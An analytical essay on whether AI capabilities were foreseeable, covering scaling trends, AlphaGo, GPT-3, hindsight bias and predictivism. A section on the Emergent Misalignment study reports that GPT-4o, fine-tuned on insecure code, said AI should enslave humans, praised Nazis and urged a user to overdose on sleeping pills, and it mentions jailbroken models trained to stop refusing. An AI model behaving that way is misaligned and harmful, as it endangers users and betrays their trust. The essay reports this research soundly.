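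### Extending the curve

The second premise concerns what people could have done with the data they had before the result. A curve that looks smooth when complete can be hard to extend from its early part, as another commenter in the 2023 thread pointed out about S-shaped curves. Ledger's first three scores fit an S-curve that levels off at 100%. Given the sampling error on 500 problems, they also fit one that levels off at 20%. The two curves give similar forecasts for the next model, about 15% and 12%, but for a model with a hundred times more compute than that, they give 43% and 18%. (Neither comes anywhere near 61%.)

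Trends also stop, as Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who has followed language models closely, pointed out in 2021 using the example of support vector machines, an older machine-learning method. People could have plotted a rising trend in the method's results on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, but support vector machines never solved it. Progress continued because researchers switched to neural networks. Gwern complained that saying afterwards that a trend continued explains about as much as saying "the trend continued because the trend continued".

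Forecasters also can't use a graph of performance against compute or spending to predict when a capability will arrive unless they know how much the next developer will spend. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, which came out the year before. The loss may have fallen just as a scaling law implied for a model of that size, but forecasters could not have learned from the scaling law that OpenAI would build such a model in 2020.

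### Knowing the curve without knowing the jump

The third premise, that the capability followed from the smooth metric, is usually the weakest. Suppose a benchmark has 50 five-step problems and 50 twenty-step problems. A model must get every step right to solve a problem, and its steps succeed or fail independently. Researchers have three small models with per-step success rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

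| Success per step | Five-step problems solved | Expected number out of 50 | Twenty-step problems solved | Expected number out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.02 | about 0% | about 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.1 | about 0% | about 0 |
| 0.4 | 1% | 0.5 | about 0% | about 0 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 16 | 1% | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 39 | 36% | 18 |

The small models appear unable to solve either set of problems. Even on the five-step problems, there is about a 50% chance that all three models score exactly zero. Now suppose the researchers measure success per step, find that it rises smoothly, and correctly predict that a much larger model will reach 0.8. That model will solve about a third of the five-step problems and about 1% of the twenty-step problems. If the researchers don't know how many steps a problem takes, they can't predict the jump even with an exact per-step curve, because their forecast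 for the benchmark could be anything from 1% to 33%.

Testing small models doesn't provide the missing information, because they score near zero whether a problem takes five steps or twenty. A nearly correct forecast of the curve doesn't help much either. If success per step turns out to be 0.85 instead of 0.75, the score on the twenty-step problems is 3.9% instead of 0.3%, twelve times as high.

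People know the number of steps in some tasks, such as ten-digit addition. But as Barak noted, they may not know what the steps are in many real tasks until a model has done them.

Wei therefore argues that a substitute metric must do more than improve smoothly. For many tasks, people care about the exact-match score. If the question is 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. To meet Wei's test, researchers would have to use small models to predict a large model's loss, then convert that loss into the large model's exact-match score. Wei and colleagues had seen the loss improve in small models, but they could not predict from this when the scores would rise. In 2023, Wei wrote that some of GPT-4's losses were predictable from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours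 were unpredictable even from models with half its compute.

Converting loss to score is especially hard before a jump, when all the available scores are near chance and show no trend to fit, and much easier afterwards. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an analysis of GPT-3's published results, fits benchmark accuracy against the loss of the different GPT-3 models, then uses a scaling law to extend the loss to bigger models. This predicts the scores of GPT-3's successors, but it only describes GPT-3's own scores, since the fit was made to them.

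### Yudkowsky and Christiano on smooth trends

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated a higher-stakes version of the same issue on a chat server. Christiano expected AI's impact to grow fairly continuously, so that very powerful systems would follow slightly less powerful ones that had already changed the economy. Yudkowsky thought a system might cross some threshold and have an enormous impact with little warning.

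Yudkowsky accepted that people would find smooth trends afterwards. However suddenly AI took over, he said, someone could point to earlier systems that had foreshadowed it. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a predecessor that almost did, but only an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. In both cases something changed continuously, but knowing that would not have helped much to predict what happened next.

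Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. A minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. People who later discover the right metric will see the same growth rate in both years. But to use that growth rate as a warning, they would have needed to have the metric at the time and to know that the trouble starts somewhere between 66 and 200.

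In comments under the transcript, Yudkowsky asked what it means to expect gradual progress on the questions that matter if nobody knows how those questions relate to the smooth trend lines. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its performance on any current benchmark. He said Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones, but that he would be sceptical if Yudkowsky couldn't propose any.

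Predicting revenue directly is a good answer to the charge that gradualists rely on meaningless metrics. If the dispute is about revenue, Christiano doesn't need to convert another measure into it. But this doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's objection that the most important milestones are often hard to define even after they have happened. For example, GPT-3 "started to be useful" without retraining, but Yudkowsky admitted that statements like that are no good for betting and are much harder to think of in advance.

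That difficulty affects Yudkowsky too. Unless someone can specify a jump beforehand, nobody can check whether the people who expected jumps did better than the people who expected trends. Christiano told him he was free to make counterpredictions, but "no saying in retrospect that reality proved you right if you don't". Yudkowsky told Christiano that it wasn't enough to say afterwards that GPT-3 had not surprised him. They agreed about what would count as evidence, and each thought the other had too little of it. They eventually found a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad on which their probabilities differed.

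### AlphaGo on an Elo graph

The two also argued about AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and then Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Go is a useful test case because it has a smooth metric with a known connection to the thing people care about. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should win a share of their games equal to

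1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Suppose a program starts 400 Elo points below the champion and gains 200 points a year. Its chance of winning a single game goes from 9% to 24%, 50%, 76% and 91% in successive years. Its chance of winning at least three games out of five goes from under 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and over 99%. The news that a computer has beaten the champion arrives suddenly, but anyone with the Elo graph and the champion's rating could have said roughly when to expect it. A commenter on the 2021 debate said this is the kind of story that would make straight-line trends useful.

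In a conversation on 21 September 2021, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, another researcher who works on AI forecasting, used numbers to try to settle whether a better metric would have shown AlphaGo coming. Christiano measured progress in stones, the head start that a weaker Go player gets at the beginning of a game. He said programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and had reached a strong amateur level in 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better than the 2012 programs, with one of those stones due to more computing power during play. That is about what the trend would give after four years. The best humans were only another one or two stones ahead.

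On these figures, programs following the trend would have passed the best humans between about 2017 and 2019, so the win against Lee Sedol came one to three years early. Christiano concluded that it was not a big discontinuity.

Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring progress in Go by handicap stones. He said Elo was the obvious metric, and that someone might have looked into the past and fiddled "their hindsight until they found a hindsightful metric". He asked what the history of computer chess would look like in pawn handicaps. Christiano replied that by a stone he just meant a fixed Elo difference, which DeepMind put at 230 points, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

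The 2014 date is strong evidence against the charge that the metric was chosen afterwards, but people still had to choose which program to test and what to adjust for. Christiano thought the fairest test was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's much stronger program of 2017. He first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of the trend, then recalculated using Elo. The new program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, and at 200 points a year that is 16 years of progress in five years, so it was 11 years ahead. He lowered this to seven to nine years to account for better hardware and for the way self-play exaggerates rating differences, then settled on about ten in a later edit. His estimate of the jump had roughly doubled during one conversation, even though the metric was agreed.

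The surprise also depended on which results people had seen. People outside DeepMind had seen two, five months apart. The blogger pinouchon (2016), in *Toughts on alphago beating Lee Sedol*, found it hard to believe that a program could go from professional to world-class in five months, and estimated the jump at 500 to 600 Elo points. At Christiano's rate of 200 points a year, the program would have gained about 83 points in that time. A lead of 500 to 600 points means the March version would have beaten the October version in about 19 games out of 20.

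DeepMind's engineers could compare each version of AlphaGo with the one before and watch the rating climb. A reader of the Astral Codex Ten summary was willing to believe that progress was continuous if you looked only at Go Elo ratings inside DeepMind's London headquarters, over about four of the 54 years of computer Go research. But the reader saw this as a reason to distrust the whole approach, because people with so many things to choose from can always find a roughly straight line. DeepMind's internal ratings may well have made the victory over Lee Sedol foreseeable to DeepMind, but they didn't help anyone else foresee it.

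But outsiders had the earlier history of computer Go. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published in early 2016 between the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, argued that this history should make Fan Hui's defeat look at least slightly less sudden. The article explained the first match in retrospect, but it could also have helped readers forecast the second.

Gwern had a different complaint about the trend line. Before AlphaGo, the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. Gwern said that progress with this method had stagnated, and that programs using it alone still couldn't approach human champions in 2021. If so, someone who extended the line in 2014 was betting that researchers would find a new method. That bet was reasonable, because the trend began long before Monte Carlo tree search,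 which was itself new in 2006. But a forecast that relied on researchers finding another method needed wider error bars than a neat line suggests.

Christiano thought that spending explained much of the jump. Individual programmers had written many of the earlier Go programs, whereas AlphaGo came from a team of 15 to 20 people at a rich company. He guessed that progress would look normal on a graph of Elo against research spending, but added that he shouldn't get much credit for the guess because it was partly a retrodiction. To forecast the jump this way in 2014, someone would have needed to know both how Elo depends on spending and that DeepMind was about to spend so much on Go.

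### GPT-3 and Penn Treebank

Researchers have tested language models for decades on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The usual metric is *perplexity*, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

In the comments on the 2021 debate, one participant posted a graph of the best perplexity on Penn Treebank over time, with GPT-3 as the last point. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by a year or two of ordinary progress. The commenter found this unimpressive and suggested that GPT-3 got so much attention because OpenAI was good at marketing, but later withdrew the word "marketing".

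Gwern replied that OpenAI had released the paper without even tweeting about it, and that many early readers had found it disappointing. People got excited about what GPT-3 could do, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which perplexity doesn't measure. Gwern measured the loss in bits per character, where lower is better, and said it wasn't obvious why a model scoring 0.80 should be useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. When the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues reached LessWrong in 2023, a commenter quoted Gwern's passage and asked at what perplexity a model can rewrite a large program or do new research in biology.

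Gwern also imagined questioning a forecaster who has only the perplexity graph. The questions are when models will solve a well-known benchmark, at what size they will start to learn from a few examples, which ability will come next, and when a model could hack its way onto the internet. In response to each, the forecaster can only offer to extend the line on the graph.

The other participant maintained that "we" would have expected similar results within about two years. When Gwern asked who "we" were, the participant said competent observers in 2018 who forecast by extending trends. Gwern then asked for a link to anyone who had said in 2018 that few-shot learning would appear at roughly GPT-3's size. The participant had no link, but said this was a far more specific question than whether language models would reach GPT-3's measured performance.

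That last remark gets the dispute about right. The graph supports the participant's claim that GPT-3's perplexity was foreseeable with what people had at the time. It doesn't support the claim Gwern was attacking, which was that GPT-3's abilities were foreseeable. The participant also made the fair point that if the people who believed in trends hadn't made any predictions about few-shot learning, its arrival didn't refute them. But they can't count it as a successful prediction either.

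Gwern may have overstated how little perplexity reveals. The participant pointed to a Google paper on a chatbot, published a few months before GPT-3, in which perplexity tracked human ratings of the chatbot's answers almost linearly. This was public evidence that perplexity was linked to the general quality of conversation. The participant expected most abilities to behave like this and thought that exceptions such as arithmetic would be harder to find. In 2023, a commenter gave a longer list of exceptions, including arithmetic, the point at which models benefit from reasoning step by step, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which the commenter thought had almost no precursor.

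A person can correctly expect scaling to improve models without being able to say which capabilities will result. Yudkowsky credited Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, with clearly predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3. But Gwern doubted that OpenAI's staff could have said in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters and become much more impressive at around a hundred billion.

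### When "it was foreseeable" is a fair verdict

Anyone who says a capability was foreseeable with what people had at the time should be able to show that, before the result, people were already using the metric or had good reason to use it. Elo for Go and perplexity for language models easily meet this standard, but the bookkeeping index does not.

Anyone who says a better metric would have shown a capability coming should also be able to redo the forecast using only the old data, including predicting how much developers would spend, and get a range narrow enough that the outcome could have fallen outside it. On Christiano's figures, a forecaster in 2014 could have predicted that AI would beat the best human Go players in the late 2010s. AlphaGo's win in March 2016 was early, but not absurdly so. AlphaGo Zero's strength a year and a half later was about ten years ahead of the same trend,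 and would have been unlikely under any reasonable forecast. For GPT-3's perplexity, a forecast from the old data is off by only a year or two.

The hardest requirement to meet is evidence, available before the result, that connects the metric to the capability and shows roughly where the threshold lies. For Go, the Elo formula provides the connection, and the threshold is the best human's rating. For GPT-3, there was some evidence about the quality of conversation, but nobody in the debate produced any about few-shot learning. GPT-2 had already performed tasks it wasn't trained to do, mostly badly, so people could reasonably have expected a larger model to do better, but they had no basis for saying how much larger it had to be.

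Finally, the method should work on cases chosen without regard to how they turned out. A forecaster who extended every trend in AI in 2014 would have been right about Go but wrong about many methods that stalled. Neither side in the debate counted both the successes and the failures, so even the favourable verdict on Go is provisional.

On this evidence, outsiders could have predicted to within a few years when a computer would beat the best Go players, but not how far ahead of humans DeepMind's programs would soon be. GPT-3's perplexity was also foreseeable. Its few-shot learning was foreseeable only in principle, unless someone can point to evidence from before 2020 that people could have used to predict what size of model would show it.

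## Why does an outcome seem obvious once it is known?

The commenter who said that competent observers in 2018 would have expected GPT-3's results was writing in 2021, when the results were already known. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*.

### The war in Nepal

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave the classic demonstration in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and a list of four possible endings. One group was not told how the war ended. Fischhoff told each of the other four groups that a different one of the endings had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

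| Ending | Average probability from students told no ending | Average probability from students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who were told an ending rated it 15 to 23 percentage points more likely than students who were told none, whichever ending they heard. They gave a British victory a 57.2% chance when told it had happened, compared with 33.8% among students who weren't told the ending. That difference cuts the surprisal of a British victory by about half, from about 1.6 bits to 0.8. Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the passage students considered relevant.

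This can be rational, because an outcome is evidence about the circumstances that led to it. If the British won, they may have been stronger than the passage made them sound. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and their answers still leaned towards it. In a third, students who knew the ending overestimated how much other students had known without it. The commenter on GPT-3 was making this last kind of judgement, about what other people could have known.

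Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied people's memories of their own forecasts in *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975). Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Afterwards they asked the students to reproduce their original estimates and to say which events had happened. For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The bias was more common after three to six months, when more than four in five students showed it.

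### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

The 2012 review *Hindsight Bias*, by Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs, divides the bias into three components. *Memory distortion* means misremembering what you predicted. *Inevitability* is the belief that the outcome had to happen, and *foreseeability* is the belief that you could have predicted it.

An outcome can seem inevitable without seeming foreseeable. An engineer may conclude that a bridge was bound to collapse because of a crack inside a beam, and that no inspector could have found the crack. Similarly, someone can believe that a model's abilities follow inevitably from its size and training data without believing that anyone could have predicted them.

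Writing a forecast down protects only against memory distortion. Ana can look up the 5% chance she gave to a score of 50% on Ledger, so she can't persuade herself that she said 40%. But she may still feel that the score of 61% was bound to happen and that she should have known.

Roese and Vohs trace hindsight bias to several causes. People fit the outcome into what they already know and recall the facts that agree with it. They also like to think of the world as orderly and of themselves as competent. And when an outcome is easy to understand, they assume it was easy to predict. This last cause is especially relevant to AI, where an explanation often appears within days of a result. A good explanation can make the result seem foreseeable even if nobody could have produced that explanation beforehand.

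### How strong the bias is, and what reduces it

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues pooled 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, someone who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Hindsight bias is a reason to discount claims that a result was obvious, but some of the people who make them did expect it.

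The original findings have held up. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, with 608 people, and found an effect of about 0.4.

Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* is closer to the situation in AI because it was about scientific results. People read descriptions of studies and estimated how likely the first result was to recur in further trials. Those who were told the first result were more confident that it would recur than those who were only asked to imagine it. So hindsight can distort expectations about future experiments as well as judgements about past ones.

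Surprise can strengthen or weaken hindsight bias. A surprising outcome makes people look for an explanation. If they find one easily, the outcome may come to seem more predictable than an unsurprising one would. If they can't find one, the bias may shrink or even reverse, and they say they would never have guessed.

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Asking them how the opposite could have happened works better, though Slovic and Fischhoff found that this reduced the bias without removing it. *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes, Faust and colleagues, 1988) reports a similar result with neuropsychologists judging a case history. Those who had to write down a reason for each possible diagnosis were less swayed by being told which was correct.

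But asking people for too many alternatives can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten showed more bias, apparently because they struggled to think of that many and took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been likely.

### Defending a forecast that failed

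Forecasters who wrote down a wrong prediction can't easily claim they knew the outcome, but they can argue that the failure doesn't count. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such arguments for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of 284 experts who made more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics. Experts whose forecasts had failed were more inclined to accept these arguments than those whose forecasts had come true.

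Tetlock had asked some of the experts beforehand how likely various outcomes would be if their view of a situation was right, and how likely if it was wrong. He could calculate from these answers how much each outcome should change their minds. When their predictions failed, they usually changed their minds by much less than that.

An example with Ledger shows how a defence can have this effect. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that scores double with each tenfold increase in compute. She thinks a score above 50% has a 2% chance if the rule is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the November result should cut her confidence in the rule to 29%. If she now says that the result was never unlikely under her rule because the new model had unusual training data, she has in effect raised the 2% to 20%, and her confidence can stay at 80%.

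She might be right about the training data. Tetlock thought these defences could be right, but he distrusted how selectively experts used them. A fair test is whether the forecaster would accept the same argument against a forecast that had come true.

"I was almost right" is a reasonable defence when somebody has measured how close the outcome was. In Quebec's 1995 independence referendum, 49.4% voted to leave Canada, so an expert who had predicted a break-up was not being absurd. It is harder to judge the claim that hardliners in the Soviet Communist Party would have kept power if their August 1991 coup had gone slightly differently. Either way, a forecaster who wants credit for near misses should accept less credit for narrow successes.

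A forecaster who predicted both an event and a date can fairly say "only the timing was off" if they want the two judged separately, but the date still counts as a miss. Forecasters on Hypermind could have used this defence for the 50.3% score on MATH, which only just met the deadline, but their timing was off by much more than a day because they hadn't expected a score of about 50% until 2025.

A forecaster can fairly defend a failed forecast by saying that its conditions were not met, if they stated those conditions beforehand and other people can check them. A forecast for a model trained with 10^25 operations is untested if the developer uses 10^26. The no-calculator rule that excluded GPT-4's MATH score was also fair, because it was part of the original question. A condition that the forecaster first mentions after the failure deserves much less weight.

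Tetlock's experts also blamed outside shocks, said politics is too unpredictable for a failed forecast to mean much, or argued that they had made the right mistake, for example by overestimating a danger instead of underestimating it. Others said unlikely things sometimes happen, which is a good defence for a well-calibrated forecaster.

### The model trained on insecure code

Researchers rarely ask other people what they expect before announcing a surprising result. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues did so in early 2025, before publishing *Emergent Misalignment*. The paper reports a surprising behaviour rather than a new capability, but it prompted much the same argument about whether people should have predicted the result.

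The researchers had *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset had 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that included a security flaw and no warning about it. They wanted to know whether the model could describe its new behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its *alignment*, or agreement with human values, at 40.

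Betley then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans, chose Nazis as dinner guests, or told a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and about 6% on a larger set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the team had found this by accident, with no theory leading them to look for it. At first Evans was sceptical and suspected that the training had broken the model. To test this, they trained another copy on secure code, and the bad behaviour almost disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, did produce it.

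GPT-4o could already write malicious advice before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, and the training made it more inclined to do so. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version published in Nature, nevertheless calls the effect "a novel capability" in its supplement. It argues that the model has to infer the malicious intention behind the code, which would be very surprising in a weak model. That inference may well require a capability, but most people were surprised by the model's praise of Nazis rather than by the inference. Forecasters also had no earlier scores to extrapolate, because nobody had been measuring the behaviour.

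Model size was less of a barrier than the first experiments suggested. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using other training data such as bad medical advice. Evans said on AXRP that the effect was probably not hard to discover and that someone could have found it earlier. If many researchers had expected it, at least one would probably have run the experiment.

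### What the survey can show

In the survey, researchers who did not know the findings read a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and rated how surprising each would be. When the paper came out, Evans reported that the respondents had found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

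Evans did not say how many people took part or what the average ratings were, and later called it "a little survey" to 80,000 Hours. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether nearly everyone was surprised or only a modest majority. We also can't convert the ratings into bits, because ratings of surprise are not probabilities.

The researchers also wrote the list knowing which results were real. Dull alternatives would make the real results look more surprising, while respondents might suspect that a strange item was listed because it had happened. How surprising an item seems also depends on its level of detail. "The model praises Hitler" is bound to be less likely than "the model gives some harmful answers to unrelated questions", and people could find the first astonishing and the second fairly plausible.

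Even so, the survey is much better evidence than anyone's memory, because the respondents gave their ratings before they knew the answer. The list also included alternatives, so their ratings can be compared with the rating of the real result. Researchers can make such surveys stronger evidence by collecting probabilities and publishing them in full.

### "Of course"

After the announcement, many people said the result was to be expected. One critic wrote on Twitter that the researchers had trained the model to undermine human interests in one area, so it was fairly straightforward that the model would do so in others. Evans replied that researchers in the survey had not expected this, and the critic said he disagreed with them.

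The survey doesn't show that he is wrong, since it covers only what other people expected. Some people probably did expect the result, and they had more reason than others to comment. If 2% of 10,000 readers had expected it, 200 people could truthfully say so, which is enough to make it look as though everyone knew.

Exactly what they had expected also matters. One commenter said that he had predicted the result and was still surprised by it. He had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would affect others unpredictably. Another said that strange generalisation was just the kind of thing he would have predicted five years earlier. Both expectations were correct, but they would have fitted almost any odd outcome. A third commenter had expected the model to get worse in general and perhaps to volunteer to hack things, so a well-informed person could plausibly have predicted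 something else.

At least one earlier idea came closer. Since 2023, people had been discussing the "Waluigi effect", the proposal that training a model to play a good character makes it easier to bring out the opposite one. But people could not tell from this that 6,000 examples of insecure code would be enough. The insecure code also had its effect on models that had never been trained to be helpful, which the Waluigi idea doesn't readily explain.

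The published referee reports on the Nature paper *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* show how such judgements can change. One referee called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another at first called the observations original and the effect "unexpected". In the next round, after many follow-up studies had appeared, the same referee wrote that it "isn't surprising that a narrow dataset can unlearn refusal".

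The referee cited as the reason a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. This is only weak evidence of hindsight bias, because the referee already knew the result when writing the first report, and "unexpected" may have meant only that nobody had intended the effect. The referee may also have thought harder about the earlier work, which the first report had mentioned.

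A better question is whether the 2024 paper would have led anyone to predict the new results. Betley and colleagues replied that the paper was about models agreeing to harmful requests, whereas their insecure-code model gave malicious answers to harmless ones. They had compared their model with a *jailbroken* model, which was trained to stop refusing. On AXRP, Evans said that the jailbroken model rarely gave malicious answers to the open-ended questions, while the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

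A commenter on the post by Turner, Soligo and colleagues pointed out that this contrast nearly disappears on the questions fixed in advance, where the two models gave bad answers 5.7% and 5.2% of the time. That is a serious objection to the original GPT-4o comparison. But Betley and colleagues later got much higher rates of bad answers on those questions with GPT-4.1, so the effect doesn't depend only on a favourable choice of questions.

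*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the explanation for the result is still contested, though one might also expect agreement about the cause if the result had been obvious. Evans suggests that the training makes the model's whole character more malicious because that is easier to learn than being malicious only about code. The details have been hard to predict as well. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the researchers then found that this was largely because the examples differed in length. When they evened out the lengths, the models could again be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

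The commenter who questioned the GPT-4o comparison also found the phenomenon unremarkable, arguing that models generalise every concept they learn, including "misaligned". Unlike most people who called the result obvious, this commenter also made predictions, including that models without the training that turns them into assistants would start giving misaligned answers after fewer steps of fine-tuning.

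## Does a successful prediction support a theory more than an explanation fitted afterwards?

Suppose two people have the same theory of why training GPT-4o on insecure code makes it malicious in general. One wrote it down and predicted the result before Betley and colleagues ran their experiment, and the other thought of it after reading the paper. Most people would say the experiment supports the theory more in the first case. But the theory and the evidence are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see where the extra support could come from.

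Philosophers of science say a theory *accommodates* a known result when someone built the theory to fit it. *Predictivism* is the view that a result supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, considers this view a paradox because examples make it seem obvious, yet it implies that scientists can't fully judge a theory without knowing something about the life of its creator.

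### Fresnel's bright spot

In 1819 the physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a French Academy competition with an essay arguing that light is a wave. One of the judges, Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disk should have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd, but another scientist, Arago, ran the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel won the prize, and by the late 1820s most physicists had accepted the wave theory.

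The philosopher William Whewell thought that successful predictions of surprising results distinguish good theories from ones merely adjusted to fit the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) summarises his argument as saying that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, so it must be true. Whewell was even more impressed when a theory built to explain one kind of fact also explained a quite different kind, writing that "No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence" (reprinted in *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning*).

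John Stuart Mill replied that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar", and that it was strange for scientists to give them much weight. He thought ruling out other explanations was more important. For example, Newton could not have shown from falling objects alone that the earth's gravity reaches the moon, because some other force might make objects fall in the same way.

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people believe in it because someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has a reason for it, and that reason plus the data makes a better case than the data alone. But a guess made without a reason is no more credible because it came before the data. If Keynes is right, we should ask the person who predicted GPT-4o's behaviour for their reasons, because once we know them, the fact that the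 prediction came first adds no further support for the theory.

### Risky predictions and old facts

Karl Popper cared more about whether a prediction could have failed than whether it succeeded. He complained that followers of Marx and Freud could adjust their theories to explain anything that happened. Einstein's general theory of relativity, by contrast, predicted that starlight passing the sun would bend by a definite amount, and astronomers could have found that it didn't. Popper thought scientists could tentatively keep a theory that passed such a test, but he didn't think passing made the theory probable. Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to a series of theories, asking whether the revisions researchers made to deal with awkward results also led them to new facts.

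Popper and Lakatos used *temporal novelty*, which means that nobody knew the fact when the theory was built. But this criterion wrongly excludes some famous evidence. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit slowly rotates in a way that Newton's theory didn't explain. General relativity explains this rotation, and physicists usually count that as strong support because Einstein does not seem to have built the theory around the rotation. In the 1970s Elie Zahar and John Worrall therefore developed the idea of *use-novelty*. A fact is use-novel for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, even if the fact was already known.

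We can usually check when a theory and a result became public, but finding out what influenced the theorist is much harder. Historians disagree even about the influence of Mercury's orbit on Einstein. A prediction published before a result may also come from a theory already fitted to that result. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who secretly runs an experiment, adjusts her theory to fit, and then publicly predicts the result.

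*Strong predictivism* holds that prediction is in itself better than accommodation, which means fitting a theory to results already known. *Weak predictivism* holds that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory credible, such as good reasons or a reliable method. Most predictivists today defend the weak version. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, thinks the main problem with the strong version is that no existing account of evidence explains why a theory's origin should matter in itself.

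### A hundred coin tosses

The best-known argument for weak predictivism comes from Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). One person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, then lists the results and predicts heads for the 100th toss. Another person writes down the same list of 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Maher found that people gave the first person's prediction for the last toss a probability of about one half, and the second person's a probability close to 1.

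Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Let r be the probability that the person has a perfectly reliable way of foretelling the tosses. If they don't, they have an even chance of being right about the next one. So

P(next toss right) = r + (1 − r)/2.

Suppose r starts at one in a billion. Reading back known results is no evidence of foresight, so r stays at one in a billion for the reciter, and the formula gives almost exactly one half. The predictor had a (1/2)^99 chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck, or about 1.6 in 10^30. After that success, the odds that the predictor has a reliable method are more than 10^20 to 1.

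On this account, a successful prediction supports the theory because it shows that the person's method works. Maher's example is the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, who arranged 62 known elements in a table in 1871 and predicted three more from the gaps. At the time, many thought little of looking for patterns among the elements. When John Newlands had presented one in 1866, somebody asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. After chemists found two of the elements Mendeleev had predicted, they became much more confident about the third. Adding two elements to the 62 already in the table gave it little extra support, so Maher concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted them.

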